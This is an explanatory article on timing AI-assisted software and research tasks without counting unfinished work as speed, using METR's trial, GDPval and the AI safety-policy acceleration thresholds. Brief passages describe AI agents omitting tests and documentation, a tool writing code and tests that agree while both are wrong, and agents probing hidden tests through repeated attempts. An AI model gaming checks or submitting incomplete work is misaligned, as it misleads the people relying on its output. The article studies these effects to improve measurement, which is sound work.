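# Holding output quality fixed when timing AI-assisted research tasks

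## What a timed comparison of AI-assisted work measures

An uplift study compares people's work with and without AI assistance. In a timed uplift study, researchers let people use AI on some tasks and not on others, and record how long each task takes. If tasks take half as long with AI, researchers can conclude that AI doubles the speed of the work only when the outputs are as good as those produced without it. A programmer who hands in a faulty fix, or a researcher who skips a check, saves time by leaving work undone, and that saving looks the same in the records as a real gain in speed. Holding output quality fixed means designing the study, or analysing its data, so that time saved by leaving work undone is not counted as a gain in speed.

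Most measured evidence comes from software development, where tools record and date nearly every step, so a software task is the easiest place to begin.

### A bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory publishes a free program that averages instrument readings from a text file. A user notices that the program ignores the last reading when the file doesn't end with a line break, and reports the fault on the project's website. Programmers call such a report an issue. Issues can also be requests for new features or other work items.

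A developer picks up the issue, reproduces the fault, finds the cause and changes four lines of code. That takes 40 minutes. The developer then runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check the code's results on inputs with known answers, and adds a new test for a file with no final line break. That takes another 10. (Some studies also keep back hidden tests, which the person or AI doing the task cannot see and so cannot write code to fit.)

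Next the developer saves the change as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history, and spends 10 minutes writing it up as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, reviews the proposal and notices that a related function for temperature files has the same fault. The maintainer asks for a fix there too, which takes the developer another 20 minutes, and then merges the pull request, accepting it into the main version of the code. Three months later a user finds that the fix fails on files from an old operating system, and somebody spends half an hour correcting it. Rework is this kind of later correction to an output that someone has already handed in or accepted.

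The measured time for a task depends on the study's stopping rule, the event that ends the timing. The bug fix took 50 minutes if the clock stops when the tests pass, 60 if it stops at submission, 80 if it stops at the merge, and 110 with the rework. This choice can more than double the measured time even when no AI is used.

The total includes only the developer's own working time. It excludes the two days the pull request may have waited for the maintainer to open it, and the time the maintainer spent reading it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), which reports a trial by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used this kind of working time, adding the time developers reported spending on each issue before review to the time they reported spending after it.

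### Assigning tasks to arms

Someone who has fixed a bug already knows the solution, so researchers can't time the same person fixing it afresh both with and without AI. Instead, they compare two groups of tasks, called arms. The study's rules allow AI in one arm and forbid it in the other.

If developers chose which tasks to do with AI, they would probably pick the ones it handles well and do the awkward ones without it. A difference in average time would then reflect their choice of tasks as much as the effect of AI. Random assignment prevents this. In METR's trial, each developer first listed real issues from a project they knew and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to assign each issue to one of the two conditions. With enough issues, the hard ones spread roughly evenly between the conditions, and the analysis can use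 the forecasts as a measure of difficulty to correct for any remaining imbalance.

Other studies randomise people instead of tasks, so some people work with AI throughout and others work without it. The logic is the same, but differences in skill between people add noise to the comparison.

Developers in METR's AI arm could ignore the tools when they didn't expect them to help. Such a design measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if people often decline.

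### Speedup and percentage change

The speedup is the average time without AI divided by the average time with AI. A speedup of 2 means that tasks take half the time; a value below 1 means that AI slows people down. Many papers report the percentage change in time instead:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1+S}.$$

| Change in average time with AI | Speedup |
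|---|---|
| 100% more | 0.5 |
| 19% more (METR's early-2025 result) | 0.84 |
| none | 1 |
| 20% less | 1.25 |
| 50% less | 2 |
| 80% less | 5 |
| 90% less | 10 |

The two scales are easy to confuse because writers often use "speedup" for the percentage. Becker and colleagues do this too, and acknowledge in a footnote that it is a mild abuse of language, since speedup properly refers to a rate.

As AI tools get faster, skipping a small amount of necessary work inflates the measured speedup more. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 minutes with AI when all the necessary work is done. If the developer skips five minutes of that work, the measured speedup is 1.33 instead of 1.25. If the full AI-assisted task takes 15 minutes, skipping five minutes raises the measured speedup from 6.7 to 10.

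A speedup is the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, so long tasks affect it most. If AI halves a 10-minute task and does nothing for a 100-minute one, the speedup over the pair is 110/105, or about 1.05. Averaging the two tasks' separate ratios, 2 and 1, would give 1.5. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much faster all the work gets done, which is usually what people want to know.

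### Why the exact multiple matters

Some AI developers use such multiples as warning thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold that the company treats as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and if automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers, among other things, a generation's worth of model improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of equivalent progress in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so that wording may change. In August 2026 Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the unpublished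 version of the same report, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). With an estimate that close to 2, a measurement error of a few percent could change whether a company meets the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, based on its expectations for future models.

Both thresholds concern the pace of AI progress, while a timed study measures how long tasks take, which is an input to that pace. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that readers could take its earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company ruled out that reading in April 2026.

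The two multiples can differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must speed up for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times (the square of two to three). Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain.

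Cotra offers an informal comparison, in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Self-reports are a weak check. The developers in METR's trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. A timed comparison would be better evidence, but only if output quality were held fixed. Suppose a study measured a speedup of 9, but properly accounting for unfinished work reduced it to 6. In Cotra's simple model, if task speedups carry over fully to labour, the implied acceleration of algorithmic progress would fall from 3 to about 2.4.

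### Outcomes that AI can inflate

The comparisons so far fix the task and measure how long it takes. Many studies instead fix the period and count how much people produce. These counts are easy to collect for software projects, which log their output automatically, but AI can raise many of them without people getting more done.

In the example of the four-line bug fix, an AI tool might write 40 lines instead, and the developer might submit them as three pull requests, one for each function and one for the test. Lines of code would then rise tenfold and pull requests threefold, but the program would still have only one fault repaired. A newer count has the same weakness. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor", according to a company post that Fortune (2026) quoted. That figure measures how much the AI agents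 were running, so it would rise if they spent longer on approaches that failed.

Becker and colleagues sort earlier coding studies this way. Three used artificial tasks that the researchers set. Peng and colleagues found that developers with AI took 56% less time to write a very basic web server, Paradis and colleagues found a 21% saving on coding tasks, and Weber and colleagues found that people satisfied task requirements at a 65% higher rate. Three others observed ordinary work and measured output in lines of code (Gambacorta and colleagues), commits (Yeverechyahu and colleagues) or pull requests (Cui and colleagues). These measures rose by 14% to 51%.

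Those percentages can't be compared directly. Peng's 56% is a reduction in time, which is a speedup of 2.3 times. Weber's 65% is an increase in a rate. If that rate is read as work per hour, the speedup is 1.65 times, or 39% less time, so Peng found the larger effect despite reporting the smaller percentage.

The researchers who set artificial tasks knew exactly what each participant had to do, but a basic web server is unlike most programming, and AI models have probably seen many examples of one in training. The field studies are more realistic but lack a fixed measure of output. METR used real issues and fixed the list before random assignment. Developers could not gain anything by writing longer code or splitting a pull request, because the analysis measured only how long each listed issue took.

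The strongest reason to prefer timing stated tasks over counting output is that it fixes what the developer sets out to do. How well the developer does the task can still vary.

### The same task at different quality

The issue in the example requires only that the program stop losing the last reading, and many different changes would satisfy it. The developer described above found the cause, fixed it and added a test. Another developer, working with AI, might accept a suggested patch that adds an invisible line break to the file before reading it. The existing tests pass, the symptom is gone, and the developer submits after 25 minutes. There is no new test, and the patch alters users' files, which nobody asked for. If timing stops at submission, both developers have completed the same task, one in 60 minutes and the other in 25. If the two were typical of their arms, the speedup would be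 2.4.

Random assignment balances factors that exist before assignment, such as the difficulty of the issue, the state of the code and the skill of the developer. It does not balance output quality, which is determined afterwards and can depend on whether AI is allowed. Developers generally submit when they are satisfied, and AI may change the point at which they are. Someone who has not written the code line by line may overlook faults in it or trust a fluent explanation of why it works.

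AI can also raise the quality of the output. It makes tests and documentation quicker to write, so a developer may spend part of the time saved on adding more of both. A plain comparison of times would then understate what AI contributed. Each study needs to check which way quality shifted.

To compare times for work of equal quality, a study needs a quality standard, a written set of conditions that an output must meet before its task counts as finished. For the bug fix, the standard might require that both functions read every file correctly, that a test covers the new case and that the program doesn't alter users' files. An output's repair time is the time needed after timing stops to bring it up to the standard. The first developer's submission needed 20 minutes of repair to fix the sister function. The second developer's might need 35 minutes, since someone has to replace the patch,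 write the test and fix the sister function.

The quality-constant speedup is the speedup when outputs in both arms meet the same standard. In the example, reaching that standard takes 80 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with it, a speedup of 1.33, compared with 2.4 when calculated from submission times.

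## How a difference in quality biases the measured speedup

In the bug-fix example, the speedup calculated from submission times was 1.8 times the quality-constant speedup. A short formula gives the size of this error for any study. Let $T_0$ be the average time per task without AI and $T_1$ the average time with it, both up to the point where timing stops. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the average repair times in the two arms, with a zero for every output that already meets the quality standard. Then

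$$\text{observed speedup} = \frac{T_0}{T_1}, \qquad \text{quality-constant speedup} = \frac{T_0 + r_0}{T_1 + r_1}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the observed speedup is too high:

$$\text{bias factor} = \frac{1 + r_1/T_1}{1 + r_0/T_0}.$$

For the bug fix, $T_0$ was 60 minutes, $r_0$ was 20, $T_1$ was 25 and $r_1$ was 35. The top of the fraction is 2.4 and the bottom is 1.33, so the fraction equals 1.8.

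The bias depends on repair time as a share of working time. Suppose tasks take 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it, and outputs in both arms are of equal quality, needing 10 minutes of repair. The observed speedup is 2, but the quality-constant speedup is 130/70, or 1.86, because the omitted 10 minutes are a larger share of the shorter task. The observed speedup can be too high even when AI slightly improves the output. If repair takes 20 minutes without AI and 15 with it, the quality-constant speedup is 140/75, or 1.87. So researchers who find no difference in quality between the arms also need to know that repair times are small relative to working times before they can conclude that their speedup is unbiased.

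### False alarms and missed crossings

Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards once AI speeds up its research tasks by a factor of 1.5. Two sets of invented figures, in minutes, show how it could add them before reaching that threshold or fail to add them after reaching it.

| | $T_0$ | $r_0$ | $T_1$ | $r_1$ | Observed speedup | Quality-constant speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 120 | 6 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 126/90 = 1.4 |
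| Missed crossing | 120 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 150/100 = 1.5 |

In the false alarm, AI seems to halve the time, but the AI-assisted work still needs 30 minutes of repair, so the company acts on a speedup it doesn't have. In the missed crossing, people spend much of the time that AI saves on extra tests and documentation. Their output needs no further work, while the work done by hand needs another 30 minutes to match it, so the company has reached its threshold without knowing it.

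The missed crossing depends on what the quality standard requires. If the standard doesn't require the extra tests and documentation, $r_0$ is zero and the speedup stays at 1.2, because repair time can't be negative and the formula doesn't count work beyond the standard. Researchers therefore need to decide before the study whether the standard includes these extras.

### Evidence for both directions

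In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reworks the results of an experiment in which management consultants did a task that the experimenters chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average, but only 60% got the right answer.

Measured by time alone, the speedup is 1.44. If each wrong answer takes another 37.7 minutes to fix, the time the unaided group took for the whole task, the average repair time is 5.8 minutes without AI and 15.1 with it. The speedup then falls to 1.05. Lijo calculates the repair time per wrong answer at which the gain disappears, which he calls the break-even defect cost. Here it is about 47 minutes.

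Physicians showed the opposite pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 participants and five patient cases. Half could use GPT-4 and conventional reference sources, and half could use only the conventional sources. According to Lijo's table, the physicians with GPT-4 had reasoning scores 6.5% higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Comparing only the times would suggest a slowdown. Nobody measured how long the other physicians would have needed to reach the same score, so the speedup at equal quality is unknown.

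METR's early-2025 trial contains hints of both effects. Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. One developer described using AI to make tedious changes that might not have seemed worthwhile without it. Others said that AI left the scope of their work unchanged, and the longer code may just be wordier. Developers who reported doing more were slowed down less than the rest, which is evidence against extra scope as the explanation for the slowdown.

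On the other side, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 when it wasn't, though that difference could also be due to chance. METR's times include work after review, so those minutes don't bias its result, but they would have been left out if timing had stopped at submission. METR (2026) reported that some developers in its follow-up trial said quality differed between the two conditions.

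So nobody can correct a published speedup without measurements of quality in both arms.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Their speedups are 2.6 and 15, and a single analyst could produce either number by deciding how carefully to check.

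Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its study in decision-making to a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer. When the experimenter sorted the answers by response time, accuracy varied with time in an orderly way.

The leading explanation is that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then answer. Someone who lowers the threshold answers sooner and makes more mistakes, even if their skill and the task's difficulty stay the same. Average time therefore depends on both people's skill and how careful they choose to be. Heitz warns that averages are even harder to interpret when the conditions being compared encourage different levels of care.

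AI assistance may well change how closely people check a draft, since that should depend on how far they trust its source. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which could look up nine figures in company filings before passing a brief to a client. In 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, he told the reviewer either the true error rate or 3%. With the false rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the missed errors came entirely from making fewer lookups. The test used one AI model with its costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently.

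Random assignment can't stop AI from changing how careful people are. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial on whether AI-assisted code is easy to maintain, deliberately left its quality expectations vague and relied on randomisation to even out the effects. Several participants were unsure how far to go in tidying the code, and they adopted a wide range of strategies. The median time on the first task was 30.7% shorter with AI. Because participants had no common finishing point, that figure could reflect both faster work and a different idea of when to stop.

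Psychologists can address this directly by controlling how carefully people work. Heitz describes his own experiment, which compared people with high and low working memory on identifying the middle letter in a short string, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder strings, both groups performed at about chance level under the tightest deadlines and reached about the same accuracy when they had enough time. In between, the high-memory group gained accuracy faster as the deadlines lengthened, a difference that a comparison at either extreme would have missed.

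Research tasks take hours, so having people repeat them at five levels of care would take a great deal of time. Setting a quality standard would take less time because it fixes one level for both arms.

Dividing each arm's average time by its share of correct answers is another shortcut that does not reliably correct for differences in care. Many psychologists use this ratio, called the inverse efficiency score, for that purpose. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, traced its history and found no validation of it for that use in the works researchers cite. They also simulated two conditions that differed only in care, and the hastier one still scored better.

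Dividing time by the share correct gives the time a person would need if they repeated the task, at the same speed and with the same odds, until they got it right. One reason to distrust this measure here is that it penalizes a wrong answer less if someone produced it quickly, even when two identical wrong answers would take equally long to fix. Liesefeld and colleagues prefer a score that compares speed and accuracy in units of standard deviations. That score handled the simulated difference in care much better, but it doesn't give a ratio of times, so it can't replace a speedup.

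### Repair time sets a ceiling

Even if the AI-assisted work took no time at all, somebody would still have to do the repairs, so

$$\text{quality-constant speedup} < \frac{T_0 + r_0}{r_1}.$$

In METR's *Research Update*, reviewers roughly estimated that an AI agent's code would need an average of 26 minutes of repair, even after passing the tests, on tasks that took people an average of 78 minutes. If the human work needed no repair, the speedup at equal quality could be at most 78/26, or 3.

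| AI-assisted time before repair | Observed speedup | Quality-constant speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 52 minutes | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 26 minutes | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 minute | 78 | 2.9 |

The 26 minutes come from four runs of an early-2025 agent, and METR calls the estimates very rough and subjective. They are no guide to current systems. But the calculation does show that once the AI part of a job is short, the observed speedup can be a poor measure of the quality-constant speedup. Between the last two rows, the observed speedup rises tenfold, while the quality-constant speedup rises by about a third.

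A larger set of tasks shows the same effect. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes, by the experts' own estimates. GPT-5 produced its versions 90 times as fast. The researchers then calculated the time for a different procedure, in which an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the AI's version and does the whole task by hand if that version isn't better than a human expert's. GPT-5's version won 39% of the time, so the average came to

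$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

and the speedup fell from 90 to 1.12. They did the same for three other OpenAI models.

| Model | Share of outputs rated better than the expert's | Speedup from AI working time alone | Speedup with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

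Ranking the four models by working time alone puts them in exactly the wrong order, and the model with the highest apparent speedup would have slowed the experts down.

Assuming that every losing output must be redone from scratch is harsh, because when other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore lets the time to fix a failed draft range from zero to that of a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit comes almost entirely from the 109 minutes of review. He compares it to Amdahl's law in computer design, by which the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Newer models should lose less often than these 2025 ones, but in this procedure even a perfect and instant model couldn't achieve a speedup above 404/109, or 3.7, unless review became faster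 too.

Better AI models may reduce the repair time, and so raise the ceiling, by less than one would hope. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker checks a draft until the errors that another minute would likely catch are no longer worth the time. When the AI improves, this worker checks for less time and lets through the same number of errors as before. Quality improves only once the AI is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile at all. Until then, $T_1$ falls while $r_1$ stays the same, so the bias grows. The model allows only one important error per draft, and Lijo hasn't tested this prediction on people.

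### Larger samples don't remove the bias

Timing more tasks reduces random error but doesn't change the bias factor, because that factor contains only averages.

In the false alarm above, the observed speedup is 2.0 and the quality-constant speedup is 1.4. Lijo puts the standard error in METR's trial of 246 issues, a measure of how much its estimate would vary by chance, at 0.08 on the logarithm of time. With the same precision, the 95% confidence interval around 2.0 would run from 1.71 to 2.34. A study a quarter of the size would give 1.46 to 2.74, and one four times the size, with developers added in proportion, would give 1.85 to 2.16.

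None of these intervals contains 1.4. The small study leaves some doubt about whether the speedup has passed the threshold of 1.5, but the larger ones remove that doubt and make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers can use sample-size calculations to work out how many tasks they need for a given precision, but not to check whether the timed work was finished.

### When a flaw can't be repaired

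The formula works only if someone can bring a defective output up to the standard and the effort can be measured in minutes. Repair times also have to be comparable. An expert who didn't write the code may take longer to fix it than its author would, and a person with AI may take less time than a person without it. A study therefore has to decide who does the repairs, and with which tools, before it measures repair times.

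Some flaws leave nothing to repair. Suppose a researcher compares two methods on data that one of them has already seen in training. The result is invalid, and no amount of editing the write-up will rescue it. If the experiment can be run again, its repair time is the time needed to do the task over. Suppose that this happens to a share $f$ of AI-assisted tasks, that someone then redoes them by hand, and that all other work meets the standard. Then $r_1 = fT_0$, and

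$$\text{quality-constant speedup} = \frac{T_0}{T_1 + fT_0} < \frac{1}{f}.$$

If one AI-assisted result in ten is invalid and has to be redone without AI, the quality-constant speedup can't reach 10, however fast the AI becomes. A study that observed a speedup of 10 would have a quality-constant speedup of 5. This assumes that somebody notices the flaw. If nobody does, other researchers may build on the result and lose time on work that the study never timed.

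Other mistakes can't be undone by repeating the task. The experts who rated GPT-5's failures in GDPval marked about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that covered wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speedups leave out the consequences of such mistakes. Injury to a patient can't be sensibly converted into minutes of repair time, so researchers have to report the rate of these failures separately from the time saved.

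Lijo's break-even defect cost is useful when a flaw takes time to deal with but researchers can't agree on how much. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and adds three defective outputs per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Readers can compare that figure with the time a defect would take in their own work.

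## Deciding when a task counts as finished

The stopping rule determines how much of a difference in quality shows up in the measured times. Researchers have less repair time left to estimate when timing stops later.

### Six stopping rules

Studies rarely use the same rule for deciding when a task is finished. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found that some timed tasks directly while others asked developers for their impressions. They concluded that readers can usually compare the direction of such results but not their size. The table lists six rules for software tasks, roughly from loosest to strictest.

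| Timing stops when | Work the time includes | Work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| the worker says the task is done | whatever the worker thinks the task needs | checks and fixes the worker didn't think of |
| visible tests pass | writing and correcting code until it passes known checks | anything those checks don't cover, such as documentation |
| hidden tests pass | also working out which unstated cases matter | readability, documentation and cases that no test covers |
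| the worker opens a pull request | also tidying, a last read-through and a written description | changes that a reviewer would ask for |
| a reviewer approves | also the changes the reviewer asked for | the reviewer's own time, and faults the reviewer missed |
| a maintainer merges the change | also fitting the change to other people's recent work | faults that users find later |

AI has the most room to change quality when the worker alone decides, because nothing in that rule makes anyone check a finished-looking draft.

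Visible tests set a minimum standard as long as at least one of them fails at the start. A project's existing tests usually pass before anyone fixes a newly reported bug, because a failing test would have exposed the bug earlier. A study that only requires the existing tests to pass may therefore count a task as finished before anyone has done any work.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, used visible tests in one of the earliest trials of AI coding tools. In 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a page and returns either the page or an error code. They gave 45, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Participants could read the twelve tests but not change them. Timing ran from when they received the starting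 files to the first saved version that passed all twelve. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without.

A participant who had passed the twelfth test had no reason to tidy the code or read what Copilot had written, and doing so earlier could cost money. The instructions don't mention requests for files outside the folder the server is supposed to share, for example. A server that answered them would have a well-known security hole but still count as finished, unless one of the tests happened to cover it. Peng and colleagues didn't examine code quality, but they note that Copilot could have raised it by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or lowered it by making the programmer less attentive.

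The saving is probably too large for a difference in quality to explain all of it. The servers written with Copilot would have needed 90 minutes more repair than the others to cancel it, which is implausible for a toy program. But if the hand-written servers needed no repair and the Copilot servers needed 36 minutes, the speedup would fall from 2.3 to 1.5. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review, reports that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller effect. Those studies also changed the tasks and measurements, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the loose stopping rule.

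Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial in which 96 Google engineers had to add a logging service to ten existing files. A task counted as complete when all tests passed, but timing continued until the engineer's last action in the code editor, so it included any tidying after the tests passed. The engineers also had to update the test files, so they wrote part of the check they had to pass. AI could weaken a rule like this, because a tool that writes both the code and its tests can make the two agree when both are wrong.

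With hidden tests the worker can't do that, but somebody has to report whether the output passed. If workers can try again after a failure, they learn a little about the tests from each verdict, and an AI agent can make twenty attempts while a person makes one. Researchers therefore have to limit either the number of attempts or the detail in each verdict.

Opening a pull request is again the worker's decision, and a developer can open one for code that fails every test. This step belongs this far down the table only if the worker expects somebody to read the result critically. AI can also write a fluent description of a change that the submitter barely understands, so two pull requests may look equally careful when they aren't. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects had merged only 65% of the bug fixes that AI agents proposed,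 ranging from 82% for OpenAI's Codex to 42% for GitHub Copilot. The unmerged fixes weren't necessarily faulty, since some were still awaiting a decision and maintainers can turn down a sound fix for other reasons.

When timing runs until a reviewer approves the work, AI can shift work from the author to the reviewer. The author saves time by submitting a rough draft and letting the reviewer find its faults, but the reviewer may spend an extra half hour that the study doesn't record.

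Approval and merging are different events, as Wittig and colleagues point out, and a merge may come much later. Researchers who take merge times from public project records also measure calendar time rather than working time. For the bug fix in the opening example, they would record more than two days, although the work took 80 minutes.

If a study counts a task as finished when the work is merged, the strictness of that rule depends on who decides to merge. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) checked who had merged 2,019 pull requests by developers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait between opening and merging was under half an hour. Hua concludes that a merge in these projects shows only that the developer considered the work done.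 A study that stopped timing at the merge would in effect be taking the developer's word for it. Researchers therefore need to state who can end the timing, as well as which event ends it.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran its trial in projects with demanding standards, where another developer typically reviews each change. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues had the developers list their tasks before random assignment and asked them to split any that would take more than about two hours. The AI arm had 136 tasks and the other arm had 110. In the AI arm, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

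Developers reported two periods of active time for each task. The first covered everything up to the request for review, including understanding the issue, writing and testing the code, and preparing the pull request. The second covered work after the first review, such as making requested changes and resolving conflicts with other people's edits. Together they were meant to cover the work needed to bring the feature "to the point that it was mergable into the codebase". On tasks where the researchers could compare the reports with screen recordings, the slowdown was almost the same, at 24% from the reports and 25% from the recordings.

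Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour regardless of how many tasks they finished. They considered paying a bonus for each completed issue, but feared that developers would then lower their standards to finish sooner. Peng's trial had that kind of incentive.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

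where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the other, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the rest doesn't explain. The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is then the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, for tasks with equal forecasts. It came to 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a speedup between 0.98 and 0.72. The forecasts make a considerable difference here. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI arm, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106.

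### What the trial's quality checks can rule out

The stopping rule was strict, but each project had its own standard, and nobody scored the finished work against a common one. Becker and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs that quality differed between the arms.

All the developers said they typically submit only high-quality pull requests. That is weak evidence that quality held steady with AI, because the survey question was about their habits on the project and didn't mention AI. A developer whose AI-assisted work was slightly worse than usual could honestly have given the same answer. The researchers also thought the pull requests from the two arms looked similar in quality, but they don't describe any blind scoring. The developers' accounts of how they handled AI code are more informative. Three quarters said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make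 major changes to it.

The amount of work done after review is a more direct check. If AI had led people to submit unfinished code, reviewers should have sent more of it back. The difference between 15 minutes of such work with AI and 9 without it suggests this happened, but could easily be chance. If timing had stopped at submission, a task that takes 110 minutes without AI and 131 with it would have counted as 101 and 116 minutes, and the slowdown would have shrunk from 19% to 15%. This check misses unfinished code that a careless reviewer approved, because the instructions told developers to enter zero if the reviewer simply approved the change.

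By the end of the study, 27 tasks had no recorded time for work after review. The researchers filled the gaps with the average for the same arm. To test how much that choice mattered, they assumed a full hour of further work for every such task in one arm and none in the other, then swapped the arms. The slowdown was 14% under one of these extreme assumptions and 23% under the other, so the missing times can't have produced the result. This test doesn't measure the quality of the tasks that did go through review.

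Scope creep, when a task grows beyond what its description asked for, could bias the result in the other direction. Issue descriptions varied in detail, so developers often had some freedom in what to build. One said that without AI he would probably have put less effort into getting some Python tooling right.

The smaller slowdown among developers who reported scope creep doesn't settle whether extra work explains the overall slowdown, because these developers weren't a random group. Those who got the most help from AI may have had the most time for extra work, and that work may still have lengthened their tasks.

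The 47% rise in lines of code per forecast hour (p = 0.16) is just as hard to interpret, partly because the count includes automatically generated files.

For the 110-minute task above, a difference in quality would explain the whole slowdown only if the work done by hand needed 21 minutes more repair than the AI-assisted work to reach the same standard. That seems a lot for code that the projects' own reviewers were willing to accept, but it is possible if the standard includes the kind of extras that some developers added with AI. If the AI-assisted work was worse, the slowdown at equal quality was larger than 19%.

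The checks make it unlikely that rough submissions or missing reviews caused the slowdown. They can't rule out a moderate difference in quality in either direction or detect faults that reviewers overlooked.

The result also describes the tools of early 2025, since the developers did most of the tasks in February and March of that year. A year later, METR wrote that developers were probably getting more speed from AI than its first trial found, although its follow-up gave only very weak evidence of how much. In a later survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed change of 3x. Self-reports were badly wrong in the trial, and METR suspects that the survey answers are also too high. Even so, the 19% is not a reliable estimate for current tools.

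### Writing the standard before assignment

A written quality standard for each task would have resolved several of these doubts. It has to exist before the coin flip, because someone who already knows the arm, or has seen the output, can easily persuade themselves that a missing test was never necessary. The developer can write the standard when listing the task and should then forecast the time needed to meet it. Otherwise, the forecast and the measured time refer to different amounts of work.

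The standard starts with the required behaviour, stated as the results the program must give for particular inputs, so that somebody else can check it. It then names the tests that must pass, the new tests the worker must add and any documentation that must change. The new tests and documentation need spelling out because AI-assisted work may well lack them. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of an issue right but left out documentation and important tests and did not follow the project's style rules. Newer models may leave out less, but researchers can only find that out if their standard covers these items.

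A task's scope needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Otherwise, a developer who uses AI to add three more features looks slow, because the extra work counts toward the task's time. An upper limit lets researchers time the extra features as a separate task.

Someone other than the worker should decide whether the output meets the standard, preferably without knowing which arm of the study it came from. Hua's figures show what can happen when a project leaves the decision to the author.

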